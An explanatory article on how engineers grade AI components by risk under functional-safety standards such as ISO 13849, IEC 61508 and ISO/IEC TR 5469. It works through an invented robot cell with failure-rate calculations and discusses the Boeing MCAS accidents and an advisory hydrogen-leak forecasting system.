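# Grading AI components by risk and judging their deviations from requirements

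## What counts as a component, a requirement, a deviation and a risk?

Machines, vehicles and medical devices often contain more than one AI component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some of these components can injure people when they go wrong, while others can at worst spoil a batch of goods. Grading AI components by risk means sorting them by the harm they could cause, so that developers and regulators know where to demand the most careful design and testing. For the components that can do harm, engineers then list how each might deviate from its requirements and judge which deviations matter.

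Grading components by risk and judging their deviations from requirements both belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems on which people's safety depends. Much of its vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, supplies common terms to the committees that write safety standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. A newer standard for cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. ISO considers this problem particularly relevant to machine learning.

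### The robot cell

Take an invented factory cell, in which a robot arm works on metal parts and people sometimes have to walk in. It has three AI components:

- (a) a person detector, which watches the cell through cameras and stops the robot when someone enters;
- (b) an optimiser, which chooses the robot's path and speed;
- (c) a sorting camera, which separates good finished parts from bad ones.

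People enter twice an hour. The robot and a person can approach each other at 3 metres per second. If the detector and the brakes respond as fast as the designers assumed, the robot stops with 0.6 metres to spare.

### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The moving arm in the cell is a hazard even when nobody is near it, but it can hurt someone only when they are within reach. Guide 51 calls this a "hazardous situation".

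Writers on AI sometimes use "hazard" differently from Guide 51. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI hazard" for the root causes that stop an AI system from doing its intended job, such as biased training data. Under Guide 51, biased data would be a cause several steps before the hazard.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Guide 51 splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A person enters the cell twice an hour, which determines the exposure. The hazardous event is the robot failing to stop when it should. With the arm moving at 3 metres per second, the person has little chance to step aside, and severity depends on the arm's weight and force. The person detector's error rate affects only the probability of the hazardous event,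 and the other factors depend on the cell.

There are other definitions of risk. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary for safety engineers, treats risk as the expected severity of harm, an idea it traces to a 1711 paper by De Moivre, and cautions that averages can mislead where rare extreme events dominate. ISO also has a broader definition, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which would make losing a customer a risk. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, the British engineering institution, mentions the broader definition but uses the one in Guide 51, as safety engineers generally do. Safety in this sense is the absence of intolerable risk, and some risk always remains.

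### Why an algorithm has no risk of its own

Suppose an engineer trains one image classifier and installs it twice. One copy sorts screws above a conveyor belt, and a wrong answer puts a short screw in the box of long ones. The other is wired to a robot's stop circuit and decides whether there is a person in the picture, and a wrong answer can break someone's arm. The architecture is the same and the error rate may be too, but the risk differs because severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm differ. *Definitions and Terminology* treats a statement of risk as a statement about how a system behaves in given circumstances, so one that leaves out the circumstances is incomplete.

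A mediocre model can therefore be acceptable in one place even though a very good one is unacceptable in another. The IET says, for example, that the benefits of AI may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision in machinery behind physical guards, but warns that this may not hold where the consequences are severe.

Components with no protective job also need to be considered. The IET points out that an AI component outside the safety system can feed that system bad data or increase how often it has to act. The optimiser in the cell has no protective job, but it sets the speed of the arm, and if it finds a faster path that swings past the entrance, the person detector has less time to detect someone. Even the sorting camera's harmlessness depends on what the parts are for, because a cracked part that it passes as good would be a nuisance in a shelf but dangerous in a brake.

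Engineers turn such reasoning into a grade, called the integrity level, which sets how reliable a protective function must be. European law has a related category, the "safety component".

### Components and their requirements

A component usually includes more than its model. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), the component is a learned sign detector, which includes both a model and the logic that runs after it to confirm a detection. Safety depends on the confirmed result. An error by the model may therefore never leave the component, and the component can fail because of its confirmation logic even when the model performs well. In the robot cell, the person detector is the network together with whatever turns its raw output into a stop signal.

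A requirement is a stated property that the component must have under stated conditions of use. The conditions matter as much as the property, since "detects people" means little without the lighting, the distance and the clothing. According to the IET, engineers should derive requirements by starting with the hazards, defining the functions that control them, deciding how much confidence each function needs, and only then dividing the work among components. The IET also warns against writing the specification around whatever data is available.

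Dividing a system's work among components creates a difficulty, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) illustrates with a self-driving car. A learned detector reports pedestrians, and an ordinary controller brakes when one is closer than a set distance. The controller can follow its logic perfectly and the car can still hit someone the detector missed because of unusual clothing or poor light. A component can therefore meet its own requirement without making the system safe, and a requirement on the whole system does not guarantee anything about a single component.

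### Fault, failure and functional insufficiency

IEC 61508 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform a required function. The OPC Foundation, an industrial-communications body, reproduces this wording in its online reference, which describes a failure as the loss of that ability or operation "in any way other than as required". For example, a damaged camera cable in a robot is a fault, and it leads to a failure if the robot then doesn't stop when required.

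The definition of failure covers a network that overlooks a person, but the definition of fault is harder to apply. In that case, the hardware is sound and the software correctly computes the output from its weights, so it is unclear what the "abnormal condition" would be. The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for classes of AI technology. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

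For road vehicles, ISO 21448 fills the gap with the term functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or wrong description of what the system should do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose following distance is incompletely specified, so the car drives too close. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector that detects obstacles at too low a rate. Either insufficiency may have no effect until a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun or an odd road sign.

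*The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an older analysis of self-driving disengagements, which are occasions when the automation gives up control or a driver takes it away. Faults caused 14% of the disengagements in that analysis and functional insufficiencies caused 69%, which suggests that much of the trouble falls outside the classical idea of a fault. Disengagements are not accidents, so the figures show what interrupts automated driving but are weaker evidence of what injures people.

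Whether the new term was needed is disputed. ISO concedes that one could treat functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but separates them because they call for different countermeasures, since ISO 26262, the standard for faults in cars, assumes that the intended function is safe to begin with. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that keeping two frameworks consistent takes extra effort and that ordinary sensor noise does not clearly belong to either. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also finds the definitions circular, because they define hazardous behaviour as behaviour that functional insufficiencies cause, and functional insufficiencies as limitations that contribute to hazardous behaviour.

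This circularity is a problem in practice because, if a limitation counts as an insufficiency only when it contributes to hazardous behaviour, an engineer has to know what is dangerous before listing insufficiencies. "Deviation" is more useful at that stage because it covers any behaviour that departs from the component's requirement or intended function, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a detector that reports a person in an empty cell and stops the robot has deviated, even though nobody is hurt.

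### Why deviation is hard to pin down for a trained model

If a conventional part such as a valve must close within two seconds, each closing either meets the requirement or breaches it. The requirement for a trained model is often about frequency. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, for example, represents the result of a sign detection as a variable T, with T = 1 for a confirmed detection and T = 0 for a failure to confirm. It bases the safety requirement on the probability that T = 0, so a single missed sign can't breach it.

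Suppose, for illustration, that the designers of the cell allow the person detector to miss one entry in 1,000, and that misses are independent. A detector exactly at this limit meets its requirement but still has a 63% chance of missing at least one person in 1,000 entries, which take 500 hours at two entries an hour. One miss therefore does not prove a breach. A detector ten times worse than the limit has about a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 entries without a miss, so 50 hours without a miss do not rule out a breach.

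Averages can also hide a component's weakness in particular situations. Suppose one entry in 20 happens at dusk, and the detector misses 1% of those people but only 0.05% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.0975%, just inside the limit of 0.1%, although its rate at dusk is ten times the limit. This is a reason to state requirements for each situation separately. *CUBICS* (2026) does this by attaching probabilistic guarantees to particular situations and to assumptions about conditions such as weather and lighting. Schnitzer and colleagues raise a similar point about groups of people. A misclassification violates the intended function in one instance, whereas similar accuracy across groups is a property of many outputs taken together.

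There may be no written requirement for the case being judged. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists the lack of a well-defined specification among the basic problems of learned perception, since the models learn from examples. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) place the missing specification in the data, with assumptions about the system contained in its architecture and training set, and assumptions about where it may operate contained in the test set. If no training image shows a technician crouching behind a trolley, the developers may never have decided whether the detector has to react to one.

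The definition of deviation therefore has to refer to the intended function as well as the written requirement. Failing to detect a person is a deviation even when the miss falls within the permitted rate, because it can cause injuries just as severe as a miss beyond that rate. The permitted rate is only how often the designers were prepared to accept such misses.

### Three kinds of departure

A component may breach its requirement under the conditions its developers built it for. For example, the person detector may miss more entries than the limit allows, or send its stop signal too late. Enough tests can find such a breach, and developers can address it by improving the component's training data or sensor, or by adding a second means of protection beside it.

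A component may also meet a requirement that is itself wrong. The IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which doesn't allow for a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. In the robot cell, a specification might let the stop signal arrive 0.3 seconds later than the layout assumes. In that time the robot and the person would move another 0.9 metres closer together, but the layout has only 0.6 metres to spare. The component would still pass every test against the specification. *Risk Management Core* (2023) attributes such gaps to missing knowledge of what the environment demands, and criticises ISO 21448 for offering guidelines on finding performance insufficiencies but no method for finding specification insufficiencies.

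The remaining possibility is use outside the stated conditions. The factory adds a night shift with dimmer lamps, or seasonal light slowly changes what the cameras see. The developer cannot simply disclaim these cases. ISO/IEC Guide 51 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in the assessment, as does ISO 21448, though the latter excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) goes further for systems without a human driver, making the vehicle's own automation responsible by default for keeping the vehicle within its stated operating conditions. Recognising that the lamps are too dim then becomes a separate requirement.

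Which kind an event belongs to often depends on how the documents are worded. Suppose the detector misses the crouching technician. If its requirement reads "any person", the component has breached it. If the requirement reads "any upright person", the component has met a bad requirement. If the requirement covers only upright people because the operating instructions forbid crouching in the cell, the technician was outside the stated conditions, though this was quite foreseeable. The injury is the same each time, but initial responsibility for fixing the problem falls to the model's developer in the first case, the author of the specification in the second, and whoever designed and runs the cell in the third.

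## How does a component get its risk grade from the system around it?

Engineers grade components from the top down. They list and rate the hazards of the whole machine, decide which functions must control each hazard and how reliable those functions have to be, and then apply those reliability requirements to the components that carry out the functions. A component's own performance doesn't affect its grade, but the developer must later show that the component is good enough for that grade.

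### From hazards to safety functions

For machinery, the procedure comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machines, and ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of a machine's controls. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains both in a handbook for designers. Designers first set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as someone defeating a safeguard. They then look for hazards in every kind of work on it, including teaching and cleaning, and rate each hazard as if the machine had no protective measures. In the robot cell, the arm could hit someone who walks in while it is working, or a technician inside the cell teaching it a new path. The designers rate these two cases separately because the arm's speed and the time people spend near it differ.

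If a risk is too high, the designers first try to remove the hazard, for example by choosing a weaker arm. If that isn't enough, they add safeguards. A safeguard that depends on the control system requires a safety function, which is a function meant to prevent or reduce harm. In the cell, the safety function stops the arm before it can reach someone who has entered.

Designers need to word this function carefully, since everything further down depends on it. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers' association, lists the details they must now write down, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the permitted response time and how often the function will have to act. Designers must also review this specification before they start on the controls. In the cell, they could use that review to catch a stop signal that may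 arrive 0.3 seconds later than the layout allows for.

### The risk graph

Each safety function then gets a required performance level (PL), from a, the least strict, to e. Designers find it with a risk graph, a branching diagram with three questions:

- Severity: is the likely injury slight and normally reversible (S1), or serious, meaning irreversible or fatal (S2)?
- Exposure: are people in danger seldom or briefly (F1), or often or for long (F2)?
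- Avoidance: can they get out of the way under certain conditions (P1), or scarcely at all (P2)?

A slight injury leads to a, b or c. A serious injury leads to c if both other answers are favourable, d if only one is, and e if neither is.

A blow from the arm can cause permanent injury, so severity is S2. Under IFA's limits, exposure is F2 if people enter more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time in danger. Two entries an hour are well below the first limit, and if each lasts a minute, people are in the cell for a thirtieth of the time, so exposure is F1. DGUV's current edition lists five factors for avoidance. Three of them justify P2 on their own: a danger that arises too fast, too little room to escape, or a danger that people can't perceive. The other two, the users' skill and the complexity of the machine's operation, count only in combination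 with other unfavourable factors. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the arm reaches a person 2 metres away in two thirds of a second, so avoidance is P2.

The stop function therefore needs PL d, which means an average of at least 10⁻⁷ but fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. A failure is dangerous here if the arm keeps moving after someone has entered the cell. Stopping when the cell is empty doesn't count towards this limit.

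The result depends on how people use the cell. If visits took two minutes instead of one, people would be inside for a fifteenth of the time. That would raise exposure to F2 and the required level to PL e, which is ten times stricter, even though the detector was the same.

Designers can also lower the result by one level if the hazardous event is improbable. IFA explains that under the 2015 edition they could argue this from reliability data or from the accident history of comparable machines with identical safeguards. A cell that relies on a new kind of trained detector is unlikely to have such a history. DGUV notes that the current edition sets the probability high by default and requires a documented reason for any reduction, but no longer specifies how to determine the probability.

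### How the standards differ

ISO 26262, which covers cars, and the general standard IEC 61508 use similar questions to assess risk but grade the answers on different scales. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), while IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL).

| | ISO 13849 | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 (example risk graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 classes | 4 classes | 4 classes |
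| Exposure | 2 classes | 5 classes | 2 classes |
| Avoidance | 2 classes | 4 classes of "controllability" | 2 classes |
| Likelihood of the event | can lower the result by one level | no separate input | 3 classes |
| Result | PL a to e | no ASIL, or ASIL A to D | SIL 1 to 4 |

Controllability in ISO 26262 is the chance that the driver or someone else involved avoids the harm by reacting in time. In the worst class, fewer than 90% of people would avoid it. A car without a driver will usually fall into this class, since nobody inside is ready to brake or steer.

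ISO 26262 doesn't apply to factories, but grading the robot cell with it shows the effect of its finer classes. People are in the cell 3.3% of the time, which is medium exposure, and controllability is in the worst class. The cell therefore gets ASIL C if the injury is likely to be fatal and ASIL B if it is severe but survivable. ISO 13849 puts a lost finger and a death in the same class, so the cell would be PL d in both cases.

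IEC 61508 leaves more of the grading to its users. The standard offers several methods as examples, although *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) describes its method as a matrix of severity and probability. According to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the draft of the next edition states that it does not select levels for the risks of particular sectors. Two teams using different methods or calibrations can therefore reach different levels for the same hazard. The target rates are easier to compare, because PL d and SIL 2 have the same band of dangerous failures per hour.

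### From the function to its components

The required level applies to the whole safety function, which in the cell runs from the cameras through the detector and the stop logic to the brakes. According to BSI, IEC 61508 can be applied to part of a safety function but does not provide a "final SIL statement" for that part. A supplier's claim that a camera is "SIL 2" therefore means the camera is suitable for a function at that level, provided the other parts are too.

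Failure rates add up along the chain, so the components share the allowance of 10⁻⁶ failures an hour. At two entries an hour, a detector with the entire allowance could miss 5 people in 10 million entries, which is one miss in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. If the logic and the brakes used a fifth of the allowance, the detector could miss 4 people in 10 million entries. For simplicity, the calculations below give the detector the full allowance.

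Which components inherit a safety function's level also depends on how the function is worded. IFA gives the example of a guard door that stops five drives, only two of which can hurt a person standing there. If the function covers all five, their failure rates add up and may exceed the limit. IFA recommends including only the two dangerous drives. The other three still stop but need no safety rating. In the cell, a harmless conveyor that stops with the arm could likewise be left out of the function.

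Engineers can also split a level between components. Under ISO 26262, two sufficiently independent elements can share an ASIL D requirement if each meets ASIL B and could satisfy the requirement alone. Alternatively, one element can take all of ASIL D and the other no safety level. The second option often appeals to developers of AI components because a conventional monitor can meet the safety requirement while the trained model does the complicated work. The arrangement is sound only if the monitor can prevent the harm without the model's help.

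### Grading the three components

The person detector (a) carries out the stop function, so it inherits PL d.

The stop function relies on an assumption about the arm's speed, which the optimiser (b) controls. Suppose the arm takes one second to stop after someone enters. If the optimiser raises the closing speed from 3 to 3.6 metres per second, the cell's 0.6-metre margin is gone, even without counting the faster arm's longer braking distance. The arm would then reach the person even if the detector worked perfectly.

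A separate speed limiter can break this connection. IFA lists "safely-limited speed" among the standard safety functions of electric drives, in which the drive prevents the motor from exceeding a set value, whatever the program above it requests. If this limiter meets PL d and the optimiser cannot change the set value, the optimiser needs no integrity level for speed. But the optimiser also chooses the path, and a speed limit won't keep the arm away from the entrance, so the designers must calculate the stopping distance for the worst path the arm could take or add a position limit. With these measures in place, the worst result of the optimiser's choices is lost production time.

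If the speed limit exists only as a penalty in the optimiser's training, or as a setting that the optimiser can overwrite, the optimiser itself performs the speed-limiting function. It then inherits PL d and is not low-risk. Designers may overlook this if they choose P1 in the risk graph because the arm normally moves slowly. That choice would lower the stop function to PL c, even though the slow movement would depend on the optimiser. IFA rules out this reasoning because a control component that limits the danger could itself fail, so an assessment of avoidance may consider only what is physically possible.

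The sorting camera (c) gets no integrity level as long as the parts are for shelves rather than brakes and the camera cannot interfere with the detector. If both ran on the same computer, a burst of sorting work could delay the stop signal by 0.3 seconds, which is too long for the cell's layout. The designers would then have to separate the two programs or develop the sorting software to the detector's level.

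### What a second protection is worth

A detector that may miss only 5 people in 10 million entries is a daunting goal, and far beyond what an ordinary test campaign could demonstrate. Suppose the designers add a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance that stops the arm when someone interrupts one. It fails once in 10,000 demands, and its failures have nothing to do with the detector's. The arm now keeps moving only if both fail at the same entry:

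1/200 × 1/10,000 = 5 in 10 million

The detector can therefore miss 1 entry in 200 and the cell still meets its target. The limit of one miss in 1,000 from the earlier example of a breach would be strict enough with this curtain in place, but 2,000 times too lax for a detector working alone.

All of this depends on the two failures being independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats two supposedly independent protections together. For example, light curtains often have a muting function that briefly switches them off while material passes through. If a technician walks in behind a tall pallet, the curtain is muted and the pallet hides the technician from the cameras, so both protections miss the technician while working as designed.

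Suppose 1% of the detector's misses happen in situations that also defeat the curtain. The detector misses someone at 1 entry in 200, or once every 100 hours, so the arm fails to stop about once every 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous operation. That rate is 100 times the target of once in a million hours and just outside even PL a.

Improving the curtain would hardly help, because its independent failures contribute only about 1% of the total. For the system to meet the target again, the detector would have to miss no more than about 1 entry in 20,000. Even if only one miss in 10,000 had a shared cause, the combined rate would be twice the target. Removing the shared cause would be more effective, for instance by holding the arm still whenever the curtain is muted.

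ISO 13849 requires precautions against common causes of failure. IFA describes a points system with eight typical countermeasures, most of them technical, in which a system with redundant channels must score at least 65 out of 100. It covers hardware causes such as dirt, overheating and short circuits. According to DGUV, engineers usually make this assessment for each subsystem. Such an assessment could miss the pallet, because the problem arises only when the curtain and the cameras are considered together. The score also doesn't measure how often two protections fail at the same time, and the calculation for the cell depends almost entirely on that number.

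### When the second protection is a person

A hazard rating can also depend on the assumption that someone will step in when the automation goes wrong. This was true of the rating for MCAS, a flight-control function of the Boeing 737 MAX that used conventional software, not AI. If even one of the aircraft's two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

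*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reports that Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". This grade is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and covers effects such as reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, could counteract it with the normal controls, and would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. It tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but didn't simulate the faults that could cause such a movement.

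A wrong sensor reading caused two accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019. It also set off the stick shaker, a vibrating warning in the control column, and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. On the first of these flights, operated by Lion Air, the stabiliser pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight. They had switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, and then switched it off for good when the problem returned. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

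This resembles the pallet in the robot cell. One bad reading started the dangerous movement and also burdened the pilots, who were supposed to protect against it. The simulator tests couldn't reveal this because they left out the bad reading that caused both problems.

The rating also affected the design, because Boeing had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a "major" hazard. In March 2016, during development, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds, so it could act during more of the flight. Pilots then reassessed the hazards in the simulator, and the classification stayed the same. Repeating the assessment was right in principle, but the second assessment relied on the same assumptions about how pilots would react.

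The two crashes killed 346 people. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions about pilots' response times, but also production pressure and weak oversight by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The hazard rating alone therefore does not explain the accidents. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. A team can follow the accepted procedure and still rate a hazard too low if nobody has tested what people do in the situation the fault creates.

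### Hardware rates and model errors

The rates behind PL d were written for random hardware failures. An electronic part burns out at an unpredictable moment, but a large number of them fail at a fairly steady rate per hour. A trained network tends to fail on the same kinds of picture, so its failures per hour depend on who enters and in what light. If entries doubled from two to four an hour, the detector's failure rate would double, while a circuit board's would stay much the same.

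Under ISO 13849, such errors would count as systematic faults, which are present in a system from its design onwards. IFA includes software faults in this category and explains that designers use measures to avoid and control them, which become stricter as the required level rises. Translating PL d into 5 misses in 10 million entries is therefore a simplification. It gives a sense of how reliable the cell's detector must be, but meeting that number would not by itself qualify the detector for PL d. DGUV also notes that the software section of ISO 13849 contains no specific requirements for AI, so the necessary measures for a trained network are missing. IET concludes that developers will have to fill this gap with other safety arguments, because the methods used to build AI differ so much from those the standards recommend.

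IEC 61508 mentions AI, but engineers disagree about what the entry means. In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) read two tables in the 2010 edition as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above. They explain that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, understandable, predictable and testable, and conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. SIL 2 corresponds to PL d, so on this reading the advice would apply to the person detector.

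Becker and colleagues read one of these tables more narrowly, as covering only AI that corrects errors, and note that it neither recommends nor discourages this use at SIL 1. They also point out that another part of the standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and control faults. The narrower reading fits the table better, since the entry names fault correction rather than AI in general. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because developers may justify an exception to their assessor. These points are of limited help to the detector's developers, though, because they would still have to show that a trained network is predictable and testable.

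Voting on the general part of the standard's new edition is due to close on 13 November 2026, and IEC registered the software part as a final draft in June (IEC, 2026). IEC says the hardware part will include new requirements on common-cause failures. For AI, the general part clarifies the scope and refers to outside guidance. The 2025 draft sorts AI software into three technology classes, according to how far existing safety methods can handle it. In the drafts reproduced by BSI, the general part applies to class I, and to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The software part also names class III, so the two drafts differ on the most difficult cases.

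The draft general part allows a SIL for the hardware that runs software of any class. The computer behind the person detector could have a SIL even if the network running on it did not. That SIL would cover processor failures, but not cases where the network misses a person while the processor is working correctly.

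## What do grading schemes written for AI add?

Integrity levels set how reliable a safety function has to be, but they don't address whether developers can show that a trained model is that reliable. They also apply only to components that carry out a safety function, so they don't cover AI that advises an operator or changes how often a safety function has to act. Standards bodies and regulators have written further grading schemes for these cases.

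The most general scheme is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) publishes unchanged under the same title. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't require anyone to use them. It grades AI on two scales. The usage level describes the AI's role in a safety function, and the technology class describes how far existing safety methods can handle it.

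### Usage levels

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | The person detector, which stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automated decisions | A model that looks for dirt on the detector's cameras and alerts a technician |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make automated decisions | A code generator that helps write the stop logic |
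| B2 | A development tool for a function that makes no automated decisions | A code generator that helps write the dirt alert |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The optimiser, if its paths make people enter more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The sorting camera, on its own computer |

The usage level doesn't depend on severity. A detector that prevents bruises and one that prevents deaths are both A1, so designers still need a risk graph to determine how reliable each must be. The levels also aren't a strict ranking. TR 5469 notes that the assessment of a diagnostic function at A2 can change with its role. If the dirt alert is the only way to learn that a camera is obscured, the stop function depends on it heavily.

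Level C is the most useful addition for the robot cell. The example in TR 5469 is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often a safety function has to act. Suppose the optimiser finds faster paths on which the gripper drops more parts, so technicians go in to pick them up four times an hour instead of twice. If each visit still lasts a minute, people spend twice as long in the cell, and the stop function needs PL e instead of PL d, as it would with longer visits. With a speed limiter and a position limit, the optimiser wouldn't need its own integrity level, but these limits wouldn't prevent the extra visits.

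Without those limits, the optimiser would have to keep the arm's speed safe, which would put it at A1. The sorting camera's level D grade also depends on the design, because TR 5469 requires enough separation. A hypervisor, software that keeps programs on one computer apart, is one way to provide it.

### Technology classes

Developers can build and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. For class III, the standards are insufficient and no known methods cover the rest.

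The class depends on what engineers can check, not on whether a model learned from data. According to TR 5469, a model can be in class I if engineers set its parameters by hand, and a model with learned parameters can sometimes qualify if engineers analyse and verify them afterwards. A formula for braking distance with three learned coefficients might qualify, since an engineer can check each coefficient against the physics. Engineers can't check the person detector's weights this way, so its network is in class II at best.

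One component can also contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I even though the network is class II or III. This is why the draft of IEC 61508 can allow a SIL for the detector's computer but not for the network.

For technology outside class I, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. Developers choose the properties they want at each stage, the methods to achieve them, and the acceptance criteria. For the detector, they might require training images of crouching technicians at the first stage and a maximum delay for the stop signal at the last. Because TR 5469 leaves the properties to be chosen case by case and sets no general threshold for success, two assessors could disagree about whether the detector is in class II or class III.

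### What each combination permits

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The table makes no exception for mild harms, so a class III detector has no accepted route even if it only has to prevent bruises. At level D, the class makes no difference because the safety case depends on the separation. So a class III component could go from having no accepted route to needing no special treatment if its designers successfully argued that it belonged at D rather than C.

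The level also determines when a component may learn. TR 5469 allows learning only during development at levels A1 to C, but also in use at level D. Ullrich and colleagues give a reason for such caution when they discuss fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so earlier proofs and validations no longer apply.

### Changing a component's role

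If developers can't verify a component well enough, they can try to make safety less dependent on it. TR 5469 describes three arrangements, which designers can combine:

- A monitor watches the AI's inputs or outputs and switches to a conventional back-up, such as turning off the power, when they look unsafe.
- A supervisor restricts the AI's output to a safe range.
- Several models work on the same task, and the system combines their answers or takes a vote.

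The speed limiter in the cell is a supervisor. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it only imitates the limiter. For example, an optimiser limited to very low speeds has little left to optimise. The limits also have to allow for momentum, because an arm at the edge of its permitted area can't stop immediately.

A monitor for the person detector could stop the arm whenever a camera image looked unlike the training data. It couldn't rely on the detector's confidence scores, since TR 5469 notes that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. If the monitor were also a trained model, the designers would have the additional task of showing that it was sufficiently independent of the detector.

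If a conventional device, such as a light curtain, met PL d on its own, the detector would be an additional protection and could move to level C, which covers extra risk reduction whose failure is not critical. The curtain in the earlier example does not meet PL d. It fails once in 10,000 demands. At two entries an hour, that is once in 5,000 hours, 200 times as often as PL d allows.

For voting, TR 5469 suggests making the models different, for instance by using separate teams, training data and sensors. It also suggests running simulations to show that they don't fail together. In the cell, a simulation would reveal the tall pallet problem only if someone had thought to include a pallet.

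### The successor to TR 5469

ISO/IEC is developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to ISO/IEC. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes part 1 as requirements for use together with functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC lists 11 April 2026 as the close of the voting and comment period on part 3's committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies can still ask for changes.

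The delay matters most for class II because the draft of IEC 61508 allows class II software only together with TS 22440. Developers of the person detector therefore can't yet follow a finished set of requirements.

### An adviser at level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air, and a leak can build up in the closed space around a ship's tank connection. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically when sensors detect hydrogen at the lower limit. Such a shutdown is costly and disruptive, so the AI warns operators earlier.

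Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model then forecasts how the hydrogen will spread and estimates the uncertainty. As the predicted concentration approaches the limit, the system recommends steps such as slowing the fuel flow or turning on ventilation. Because the operators decide whether to take these steps and the shutdown relies only on the sensors, Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D.

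The models' training and test data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen leaking into a channel 5.8 metres long. On held-out tests, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points, or 1.8 if the forecasting model received the true leak rate. An error of 2.5 points is large compared with a limit of 4%, but the tests included concentrations up to 28%, and the average doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were near the limit.

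The direction of the errors is more worrying, because the networks severely underestimated the few leaks in the data that exceeded 1 gram per second. The system would therefore underestimate the danger when a leak was at its worst. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as a reason to keep the AI in an advisory role. They also call their results a proof of concept, not evidence that the system is ready for ships.

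### Is advice harmless?

A wrong forecast can't keep the valves open, which is a strong argument for level D. But the AI receives copies of the shutdown's sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low would give both a wrong value. The AI is also meant to reduce the number of shutdowns, and so to change the demand rate, which is the example TR 5469 gives for level C.

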